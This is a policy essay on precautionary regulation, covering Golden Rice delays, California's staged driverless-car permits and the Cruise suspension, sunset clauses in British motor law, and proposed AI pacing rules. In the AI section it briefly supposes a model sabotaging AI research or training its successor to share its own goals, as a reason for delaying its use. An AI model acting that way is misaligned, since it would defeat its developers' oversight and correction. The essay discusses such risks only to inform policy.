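In *Disembedding grain*, Stone and Glover (2016) argue that breeding problems held Golden Rice back much more than its opponents did. The first seeds that the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines received, in January 2001, were a type of rice grown in the United States, so breeders had to cross the new genes into varieties that suit Asian fields. More than fourteen years later, their best versions still yielded less than the same rice without the new genes.

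The developers reported the same problem. In field trials in 2012 and 2013, the rice reached its target for beta-carotene but on average yielded less than the local varieties that farmers preferred. PhilRice (2014), the Philippine partner in the project, announced that the developers would turn to other versions of the rice, which would take longer. Militants had wrecked one of the trial sites in August 2013, but PhilRice blamed the delay on the low yields.

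The rice available in 2002 was also much less nutritious than later versions. The first version had about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and scientists did not report versions with around twenty times as much until 2005. Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* reports that Stone and Glover later called the idea that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly".

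Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that they had taken the date from experienced breeders, and that regulation had helped cause the technical problems. Scientists insert new genes at random places in a plant's DNA, and each successful insertion, or "event", needs its own approval. Testing many events at once would have been faster but very expensive under these rules, so developers bred from very few.

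The Philippine trials partly support this. The developers had concentrated on one event, GR2-R, and had to turn to others when it yielded poorly. If approval had been cheaper, they might have tested more events side by side and found the problem sooner. This is a reason to think that regulation added some years of delay, but it does not make 2002 a realistic date. A loss of several hundred thousand healthy years of life in India is plausible if developers would have had good seed by the late 2000s under lighter regulation. The estimate of 1.42 million is probably too high, even under the pessimistic forecast of the rice's effects.

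The benefit of Golden Rice also depends on what else governments do about vitamin A deficiency. In the Philippines, vitamin supplements, fortified food and better nutrition education cut the rate among children from 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008. Wesseler and Zilberman reply that the deficiency persists in South Asia and Africa, and that the rice would be a cheap addition to other methods. That seems right for India, where the deficiency was still common, though the rice would have had to reach the children most at risk.

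Opponents did eventually stop Golden Rice when it was ready to plant. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow it in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in April 2024 after Greenpeace and others sued.

### Why the victims of delay are hard to see

When a regulator approves a dangerous product, the people injured can often identify the cause. Thalidomide produced a rare pattern of injuries, and mothers knew what they had taken. The cause was harder to identify with Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004, because it raised the risk of ordinary heart attacks and nobody could say for certain which ones it had caused. But patients knew they had taken it, so tens of thousands brought claims, and Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion.

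People harmed by a delay are hard to identify. Someone who dies for lack of an unapproved drug has usually never heard of it. A child in India who went blind in 2008 might have kept her sight with Golden Rice, but a vitamin capsule might also have saved it, and she might never have eaten the rice, so nobody can say for certain that the delay harmed her.

This gives officials a reason to be too slow. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for holding up thalidomide, while a reviewer who approves a good drug a year early can expect little public thanks. Officials would have similar incentives if they had to approve AI models, as some bills propose. Drug companies push for speed because every month of waiting costs them sales, and after 1992 they paid for faster reviews. But they have little reason to campaign for a drug they never developed because testing would have cost too much, and such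 drugs may account for much of the fall Peltzman measured.

People with AIDS in the 1980s were unusually visible victims of delay because they knew their diagnosis and which drugs were in trials. In October 1988 they protested outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency made it easier to get promising drugs early.

The victims of delay are hard to identify, so estimates of their number are hard to check. *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, repeated the 1.42 million figure and claimed that the rice had been ready except for regulatory approval. A doctor can examine a child wrongly listed as a thalidomide victim and correct the mistake. But if the Indian estimate assumes that the rice was ready five years earlier than it was, that adds about 765,000 lost years, and no individual case could reveal the error.

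## What has staged permission for driverless cars shown?

Driverless cars are easier to judge than Golden Rice because they already share some streets with human drivers and their operators must report crashes. Hardly any children have eaten Golden Rice, so nobody can count how many it would have saved. California let driverless cars onto its roads by staged permission, which allows a company to do more as evidence of safety accumulates. Some AI companies release new models in a similar way.

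### California's three steps

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. A company needs the DMV's permit before it can get the CPUC's, according to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency.

| Step | DMV permit | CPUC permit for passengers |
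| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing with a safety driver | Available since September 2014 | Pilot permit, no fares |
| Testing with nobody at the wheel | Available since April 2018 | Pilot permit, no fares |
| Commercial service | Available since April 2018 | Deployment permit, fares allowed |

The dates come from PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). Under the original rules, a company testing cars had to report every crash to the DMV, but a company with a commercial permit did not, so the DMV was entitled to less information once the cars were in wider use. A federal order has required crash reports from both since 2021.

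The DMV has since revised its rules. Sierra Daily News reports that a company testing ordinary-sized vehicles must now complete 50,000 miles at each stage. The company must also prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. Human drivers in the cities where the driverless taxi company Waymo operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with five times that rate would have roughly a 40 percent chance of finishing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The DMV therefore has to rely on the safety case and on monitoring after each step.

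Arizona had no comparable series of permits, so comparing the two states shows roughly how long California's permits delayed driverless service. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. Waymo probably spent some of those three years adapting its cars to a denser and hillier city.

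### Cruise loses its permits

In June 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, became the first company to reach the final stage, permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, though only at night and in part of the city. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge fares across the city at any hour, although the fire department had complained that the cars got in its crews' way. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

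On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said Cruise did not mention the dragging and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection but had not told the officials what happened after the first stop.

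On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. This returned Cruise to the first stage of permission, testing with safety drivers. Cruise soon halted its driverless cars in other states too, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine.

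California withdrew Cruise's permission within 22 days of the crash, without a new law and without stopping Waymo. That is a considerable advantage over a moratorium, which would have stopped both companies. But the DMV relied on Cruise to describe the crash, and learned that Cruise had left something out only because another agency knew more. Suspending Waymo now would also be harder than suspending Cruise was, because many passengers would object. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026.

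### How safe are Waymo's cars?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crash count with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage records for the same areas. They exclude freeways, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

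| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals treat the human rates as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

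Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. At intersections, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles, while Waymo had 15. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo and an expected 169 for human drivers, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault, and careful driving can't always prevent a car from being hit from behind.

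Waymo produced this comparison itself, so it should be checked closely. The crash reports are public, and Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo raises its estimate of human drivers' injury-crash rate because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent.

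The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the federal crash reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Among these crashes, Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, close to the company's own figure.

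The reduction was smaller for police-reportable crashes of all kinds, at 68 percent. It was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so the researchers could count 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise but could not tell whether Cruise's cars crashed more often than people do.

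The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo accounted for old cars by comparing Waymo's vehicles with recent models driven by people. Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

Empty journeys are a more serious complication, as Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. A crash is less likely to hurt anyone when the car is empty, but that can't explain most of the improvement, because airbag crashes fell just as much as injury crashes. The larger problem is that a robotaxi may drive almost twice as far as a private car to provide the same trip, because private cars hardly ever travel empty. If half the miles are empty, an 82 percent reduction per mile becomes about 64 percent per mile with a passenger.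 That is still a large improvement, and human taxis drive empty miles too.

### Too few miles to measure deaths

Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have about three over the distance Waymo has covered. With so few expected, one bad crash could change the result.

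In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, but its cars had been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. A simple death count includes such crashes even when the driverless car was not at fault.

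The large fall in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars also prevent deaths. But the comparison covers only surface streets in five places with almost no snow. Many fatal crashes happen on faster roads, where mistakes are more dangerous, and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison there.

### Driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars that October.

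The cars still make mistakes that few human drivers would. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

No federal agency approves a new car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order recalls. The standards don't cover how well a car must drive itself. NHTSA plans to write tests for that and hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

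The federal government does control cars that don't meet its standards, such as those without a steering wheel or pedals. In July 2026 NHTSA let Amazon's Zoox charge fares in such cars once state and local authorities agree, but capped deployment at 2,500 cars over two years (ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026)). Techdirt reports that Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without seeking an exemption from the standards, and that NHTSA is investigating.

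Congress has made more progress on trucks than on cars. In May a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a bill that would require makers of driverless trucks to show that the trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. For cars, a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 by 12 votes to 11, with members divided over how far it should override state rules (Smart Cities Dive (2026)). There was still no agreement on the car bill by June (Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

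Some of the remaining local objections aren't about safety, so better crash figures would not settle them. In November 2026, a bill to allow driverless service in Washington, D.C. stalled in committee, partly because drivers might lose their jobs (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

### Slightly better or nearly perfect?

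*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared two policies for when to allow widespread use of driverless cars. One allows the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Its model covered 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve.

Over 30 years, waiting to release driverless cars did not reduce total deaths in any scenario. In some scenarios, deaths were about the same under both policies, and in others, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that over 15 years, earlier release saved more lives in nearly all conditions.

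The first cars contribute little to these totals. If human drivers alone would cause 40,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10 percent safer and drive a tenth of all miles would save 400 lives a year, while cars that are 75 percent safer and drive half of all miles would save 15,000. Releasing the early cars is valuable mainly if it brings the larger savings sooner, by letting companies learn from wider use and giving the cars longer to spread.

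This makes the model's results depend on how much early release speeds later improvement. If a company can learn almost as much from a small fleet as from a large one, waiting does less harm. If an early disaster leads the public to reject the cars, releasing them early could delay the better ones. Kalra and Groves also assume that someone can tell when a car is 10 percent safer. Proving a 10 percent lower death rate would take billions of miles of driving, more than any company can do before release.

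Staged permission is a reasonable answer to that last problem, because a small fleet can produce evidence on injuries long before there is any on deaths. Waymo's injury record is already in the range that Kalra and Groves treated as nearly perfect. The argument for waiting until the cars are much better than people is therefore far weaker on the streets Waymo covers, though it may still apply to companies that don't publish enough data to judge.

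### Did Congress cost lives in 2018?

The House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017. The Senate's version, the AV START Act, never reached a vote and died at the end of 2018. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue in the Washington Examiner that either bill would have brought in driverless cars sooner and saved many lives. They point to more than 278,000 road deaths from 2018 to 2024, but accept that the bills would not have prevented them all. They also say there was already clear evidence that the cars were safer than the average driver.

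No such evidence existed for driverless service in 2017. Nearly every test car still had a safety driver, and Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without one only in February 2023. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Researchers have since measured the safety of a very different system.

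The bills would also have done little for Waymo directly. Their main practical change was to raise the number of cars each manufacturer could sell a year without meeting the usual safety standards, from 2,500 to up to 80,000 or 100,000. Waymo's cars had steering wheels and pedals, so they did not need the exemption. Arizona already let them operate, yet the service there stayed small for years. The bills could have helped companies like Zoox, and a national framework might have attracted more investment.

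Even a much faster start would have saved few lives by 2024. If Waymo had driven ten times its roughly 50 million driverless miles, it would have replaced an amount of human driving that causes about six deaths. If the failure of the bills did slow the technology down, most of the resulting deaths will come in later years, when driverless cars could otherwise have been doing a large share of the driving.

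## Why do some precautionary rules outlive their reasons?

The NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules 18 months after specialists agreed that the most common experiments were safe. Britain kept its 20 mph limit for 24 years after a Royal Commission recommended abolishing it.

| Rule | Imposed | Strong contrary evidence | Loosened | Who could change it | Route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
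| Red flag for road engines | 1865 | 1873 | 1878 | Parliament | New statute |
| Walking pace for light vehicles | 1865 | 1881 | 1896 | Parliament | New statute |
| 20 mph limit for cars | 1904 | 1906 | 1931 | Parliament | New statute |
| Stricter approval of American drugs | 1962 | 1973 | 1992, faster reviews only | Congress | New statute |
| Ban on supersonic flight over land | 1973 | 2003 | Not yet | FAA | Agency revision, after an executive order |
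| Pause on some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | 1975 | 1975 | The scientists and their funders | Conference statement |
| Containment of recombinant DNA | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | NIH | Agency revision |
| European halt on modified crops | 1998 | 1999 | 2004 | Member governments | New labelling law, then approvals |

The dates for contrary evidence are partly a matter of judgement. The steam tricycle case of 1881 is an early choice, because hardly anyone owned such a machine then. If the count starts in 1893, when petrol cars were already on sale in France, Parliament took three years to act instead of fifteen. The 1906 entry is the majority opinion of a commission, and the 1999 entry is a scientific committee's finding about one country's ban on two kinds of maize. The last column leaves out the trade ruling against the European halt because it came two years after approvals had resumed.

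### What separates quick revision from slow?

How quickly a rule can change depends on who has the power to amend it, but someone also has to want the change. The NIH's record fits the idea that an agency can change a rule faster than a legislature can. The FAA was slow even though it wrote the supersonic ban itself and could have proposed a noise standard at any time. Twenty-two years passed between the flight that showed a sonic boom could be softened and the presidential order that made the agency act. Parliament had to pass a statute for every change, but it exempted light cars eight months after their supporters formed an association.

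Exit conditions helped when they specified something people could find out. The biologists' conditions in 1974 did this, unlike those of the European governments. The FAA's reason for its ban was that nobody knew what level of sonic boom people would accept. The agency could have turned this into an exit condition by setting a deadline for finding out.

Organised opposition explains the speed of the 1896 repeal fairly well, and it probably helped the biologists too. It explains the 20 mph limit much less well. British motorists had clubs, money and allies in Parliament, yet the limit lasted until 1931. They disagreed about what should replace it, and they could ignore it in the meantime. Ireland had inherited the same law, and a member of its parliament called it one "we proceed to break every hour of the day" (Dáil Éireann, 1924). If people can break a rule without much risk, they have little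 reason to spend years getting it repealed.

Finally, some rules last because they stop people from gathering the evidence that would justify changing them. This best explains the difference between the NIH and the FAA. Biologists working under containment did thousands of experiments with the bacteria the rules covered. The supersonic ban kept airliners from making booms over towns, so the FAA learned almost nothing more about how communities would react to quieter ones. Evidence was not enough to change the rules in Europe, however, though farmers elsewhere were already providing it by growing modified crops on a large scale.

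Eight rules are too few to distinguish between four explanations with any confidence, especially since the biologists had all four advantages to some degree. Still, the comparison suggests that moving a rule from a legislature to an agency isn't enough to keep it up to date.

### The three-year law that lasted 27 years

A sunset clause is supposed to solve this problem by making a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Parliament put one in the Motor Car Act 1903, which was due to expire on 31 December 1906.

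The Royal Commission was still taking evidence in March 1906, when John Scott Montagu, by then Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, suggested continuing the Act for another year to avoid rushed legislation. Earl Russell agreed that new legislation was unlikely that session, but told the Lords he would be "very sorry indeed to see the present Act continued indefinitely" (Hansard, 1906). The government promised to renew the Act for twelve months and hoped to introduce a new bill before the renewal expired.

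The government renewed the Act by listing it in the Expiring Laws Continuance Bill, which Parliament passed every year. A short clause in the bill extended all the temporary laws in its schedule at once. The 1912 bill continued most of them until the end of 1913, and they would "then expire, unless further continued" (Hansard, 1912). A government that had no time to write a new motor law needed only to leave one line in the schedule. In 1908 the minister responsible, John Burns, said he could not promise a new law that session and would renew the Act instead.

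Members had little chance to object. When one asked in 1908 whether the House could discuss the Motor Car Act's place in the bill, the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, replied that he understood members could not debate the merits of individual Acts (Hansard (1908)). In 1912 the schedule contained 36 Acts, and the Commons considered it close to midnight. One member pointed out that the whole purpose of yearly renewal was to make Parliament reconsider the Acts each year, and that passing the list without discussion defeated it. An attempt to renew the Acts for only six months, so that the House would have to examine them properly, failed by 214 votes to 113.

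Parliament renewed the Motor Car Act in this way sixteen times. In 1922 a select committee finally examined the practice. It found that members could propose adding an Act to the list or dropping one, but not amending one. The bill came so late in the session that there was hardly any time to debate it. In a passage a minister read to the Commons, the committee concluded that the system kept experimental laws going "without either suitable amendment or adequate discussion" (Hansard (1922)).

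The committee's main remedy was to make many of these laws permanent. It presumed that an experimental Act that Parliament had renewed for years without opposition should become permanent unless it was obsolete. But members of Parliament could only renew the motor law as it stood or have no motor law, so their failure to oppose renewal was weak evidence that they approved of the law.

The transport ministry had promised to replace the Motor Car Act, so on 28 July 1922 its spokesman moved to keep the Act temporary. The committee's chairman objected that the same could be said of almost every Act on the list, and the spokesman gave way. Viscount Curzon protested that the government itself had admitted the Act was obsolete.

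The schedule that the Commons approved that afternoon, printed in Hansard (1922), also made permanent what remained of the Locomotives Act 1865, the red flag law. That law had therefore been temporary too, and Parliament had kept renewing it in the same yearly bill. The Expiring Laws Act received royal assent on 4 August 1922, 26 years after Parliament had exempted light vehicles from the 1865 rules. Parliament loosened those rules in 1878 and 1896 by passing separate statutes, and never used the expiry date to do so.

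The promised replacement took eight more years. In 1927, *Commercial Motor* described a draft that still left open whether cars should have a speed limit at all. The *Road Traffic Act 1930* specified "No limit" for ordinary passenger cars. The new speed provisions took effect on 1 January 1931, according to the London Gazette's *Road Traffic Act, 1930* (1930).

### Would yearly renewal have brought reform sooner?

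Ireland provides a rough test, because it kept the Motor Car Act 1903 temporary after Britain made it permanent. The new Irish state inherited both that Act and the 1865 Act. In December 1922, a minister introducing the state's first continuance bill said such laws were mostly renewed "as a matter of course" (Dáil Éireann, 1922).

Two years later the Irish government proposed to make the Motor Car Act permanent. A deputy named Cooper objected that the British Parliament had passed it after a week's debate, when members knew very little about cars. He thought a yearly deadline would give critics a regular chance to press for something better, and predicted that without one, reform would be many years away. Another deputy called the deadline "a perpetual stimulus" to the government.

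The minister in charge replied that the deadline was not real. Ireland could not do without its only law on motor traffic, he argued, so the Dáil would have to renew it every time, and the government would feel that it had dealt with the matter for another year. He said they were "rather postponing the question of reform than hastening it". But he did not think the point worth a fight and accepted Cooper's amendment.

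The Irish Statute Book shows the Act still on the yearly list in 1931, and Ireland did not replace it until 1933, nine years after the debate. Britain replaced the law eight years after making it permanent. Ireland had about a third as many cars per person, so its government was probably under less pressure to act. Even so, there is little sign that the yearly deadline sped up the replacement.

Both parliaments also faced an all-or-nothing choice. The 1903 Act contained the speed limit, but also the requirements for number plates and driving licences and the offence of reckless driving. A member who thought 20 mph was absurd could not let the limit expire without losing the rest. If Parliament had attached the expiry date to the speed limit alone, members could have credibly threatened to let it lapse.

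### When does expiry force a review?

"Temporary Legislation" (2007), by the American legal scholar Jacob Gersen, is the best-known general account of temporary laws. Making a law temporary shifts the burden of assembling a majority from the people who want to change it to the people who want to keep it. Legislators also get to decide a second time, when they know more. Gersen thought this especially useful for newly recognised risks, because a legislature may overreact to a fresh danger and can correct itself once the alarm has passed.

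Dickinson and Frazier (2025) make a similar argument about AI in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, where they say that a law with a sunset clause "must earn renewal with evidence".

Gersen's argument depends on a law's supporters having to make some effort to renew it. Parliament renewed the Motor Car Act sixteen times, but putting 36 laws into one bill meant this took almost no effort. The decision on renewal is better than the original one only if somebody has collected information in the meantime and the legislature can act on it. Britain had the Royal Commission's report, but Parliament renewed the Act through a procedure that did not allow amendments.

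Sofia Ranchordás, who studies temporary laws in Europe and the United States, puts more weight on evaluation. In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) she distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws. A sunset clause sets an expiry date, which by itself provides no comparison and no evaluator. An experimental law applies for a limited time to some people or places, so that officials can compare the results with what happens elsewhere before deciding whether to extend it. The 30 mph trial in Oxford in 1933 was a crude version of such a law.

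Britain introduced its 70 mph speed limit in December 1965 as a four-month trial. The government extended the trial while the Road Research Laboratory collected casualty figures, and made the limit permanent in 1967. Because the limit was temporary at first and the laboratory was evaluating it, ministers had to defend it with evidence of its effects, although critics could dispute the laboratory's figures.

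The American drug fee law of 1992 has worked differently. It expires every five years. Without a renewal, the FDA would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers, and drug companies would lose the FDA's deadlines for reviewing their drugs, so they negotiate new terms each time. In 2007, three years after Vioxx was withdrawn, Congress used the renewal to tighten the rules, giving the FDA power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale. The drawback is that expiry also gives the companies a regular opportunity to bargain with their own regulator.

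Dickinson and Frazier would add a formal review, with a law stating in advance who carries it out, what they measure and which findings lead to repeal. They doubt that American legislators will do this, because it means paying for evaluators and admitting mistakes. The British experience supports their doubt, since ministers found it easier to renew the Motor Car Act every year than to write a better one.

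### When a useful safeguard lapses

A sunset clause can also end a rule that people still need. In July 1922, during the same debate on expiring laws, the Commons learned that a wartime order on selling bread by weight would end on 31 August. The government had withdrawn the bill meant to replace it, and no new law could take effect before January. A minister agreed to extend the order to cover the gap, though some members objected that bakers had put up with it long enough.

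The result was worse for American chemical plants. From 2007 the federal government inspected the security of plants holding chemicals that terrorists might steal or blow up, under a law that Congress had to keep renewing. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the law lapsed on 28 July, ending the inspectors' authority over the plants. Nobody can say how many attacks the programme had prevented, which was a fair reason to ask for a review. But the programme ended because Congress missed the deadline, without a review having found it useless.

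Legislators can also loosen a rule because its original reason has gone, even though it has proved useful for something else. Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph in 1974 to save oil. After the shortage passed, and with drivers in the western states resenting the limit, Congress relaxed it in 1987 and abolished it in 1995. Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009) estimated that the higher limits led to about 12,500 additional deaths over the following decade. The number depends on their model, but the direction fits what Elvik and colleagues found about speed and deaths.

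Whether a rule should lapse or continue when its term ends therefore depends on which mistake is easier to correct. If a speed limit lapses by accident, a legislature can restore it within weeks, though some people will have died in the meantime, but it cannot recall an organism that has escaped and spread. For dangers like this, a rule that stays in force until someone reviews it is safer than one that expires if nobody does, provided the reviewer has a deadline and the power to change the rule.

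## Which pacing rules for AI are proposed or in force?

No American law yet limits how fast a company may develop more capable AI. By 8 December 2026, state and federal legislators had proposed several such limits, and the most detailed proposals would let an agency adjust the limits without a new statute. The federal government has already intervened in the release of finished models, and in June it forced one company to withdraw two. AI companies have restricted or shelved other models on their own.

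These are the main bills and measures, with their status on that date.

| Rule | What it limits | Who measures | Who could loosen it | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act, California | Compute for recursive self-improvement, and how soon a new model may help train others | Independent evaluators, who check companies' monthly reports | The state's emergency services office, every quarter | No, introduced 7 December |
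| SAFE AI Act, federal | Growth in capabilities, internal use and release | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Department | No, discussion draft |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, federal | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI until new rules exist | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The department for the pause, Congress for the ban | No, unveiled 23 September |
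| MONITOR Act, federal | Release of advanced models | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No, introduced 3 December |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nothing directly, but officials may examine models before release | Federal officials | The president | No, voluntary |
| Export controls of June 2026 | Distribution of two Anthropic models | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | Yes, until 1 July |
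| Companies' own decisions | Release of their own models | The company | The company | Only while the company chooses |

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

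The signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI development later if it moved too fast for developers to keep up, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. To slow it today, a government would need, for example, a reliable way to find out what a company's chips were being used for.

Some members of Congress responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Rep. Whitesides's office, which puts the number of signers at more than 1,300, says the bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to track how far AI systems research and develop their own successors. A later limit could be based on those measurements.

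### Four ways to limit development

A week after the letter, members of the AI Futures Project published four options for capability pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They recommend starting with the simplest and moving towards rules that would work better but are harder to run.

The simplest pacing rule is the temporary training pause that Gan modelled, during which all compute would go to outside customers. The pause would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Lifland and colleagues see it as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can safely resume.

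A looser version sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. A company with 200,000 chips would have to use at least 140,000 for customers and 50,000 for safety research, leaving at most 10,000 for everything else, including training stronger models. Outside auditors with extensive access to the company would check the split.

The auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, because one experiment can serve both. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. To address this, Lifland and colleagues would require the company to publish all the code and results from its safety share, with few exceptions. The company would then have little reason to use that share to pursue a commercial breakthrough, because its rivals could read about it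 the same day. The drawback is that any capability advance from the safety work would also reach every rival.

A fixed share also allows more work as a company adds chips. If the company in the example tripled its chips to 600,000, its remaining 5 percent would grow from 10,000 chips to 30,000. So Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities directly and adjust the shares accordingly. They suggest using a single score that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and keeping some of the tests private so that companies can't game them.

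The government could limit which models may automate AI research instead of setting compute shares. Lifland and colleagues would allow only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. If a model finished training in January, its developer could sell it immediately but could not use it for AI research until October. Each generation of AI would therefore wait at least nine months before helping to build the next. The wait would also give people time to study a model before it could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. Enforcing this rule would require a way to tell whether employees are using a model for AI research or ordinary programming.

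Lifland and colleagues think the best option in principle is a maximum level of risk for each company, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. A company could advance quickly when it had strong evidence of safety, and it would have reason to choose a safer design even if that design were ten times less efficient. They give the 1 percent figure only as an example, but it is high. A company that stayed at that level would run about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over one year and about 45 percent over five years. They admit that risk estimates are subjective, which makes this option the easiest for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

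IFP, an American think tank, proposes slowing AI only under certain conditions. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as running existing models for more users or building new applications. IFP would wait until then because slowing AI has downsides, including delayed cures and slower economic growth.

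### Could the government do this already?

Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require pacing now with little preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that agencies have only the powers that statutes give them, and that no American statute mentions compute shares or capability caps. The government would probably have to rely on an emergency economic powers law or the Defense Production Act, and nobody has used either to pace a technology. The Supreme Court has ruled 6 to 3 that the emergency law does not authorise peacetime tariffs, so it might well reject an even newer use of that law.

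Lifland and colleagues are probably right that a company could comply within weeks, since moving chips from training to serving customers is a familiar task. But a company that refused would have a good chance of winning in court, so a lasting limit probably needs a new law.

### California's speed limits

State senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, the first day of California's legislative session. His office's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* uses the employees' word, "pacing", while CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls the limits "speed limits".

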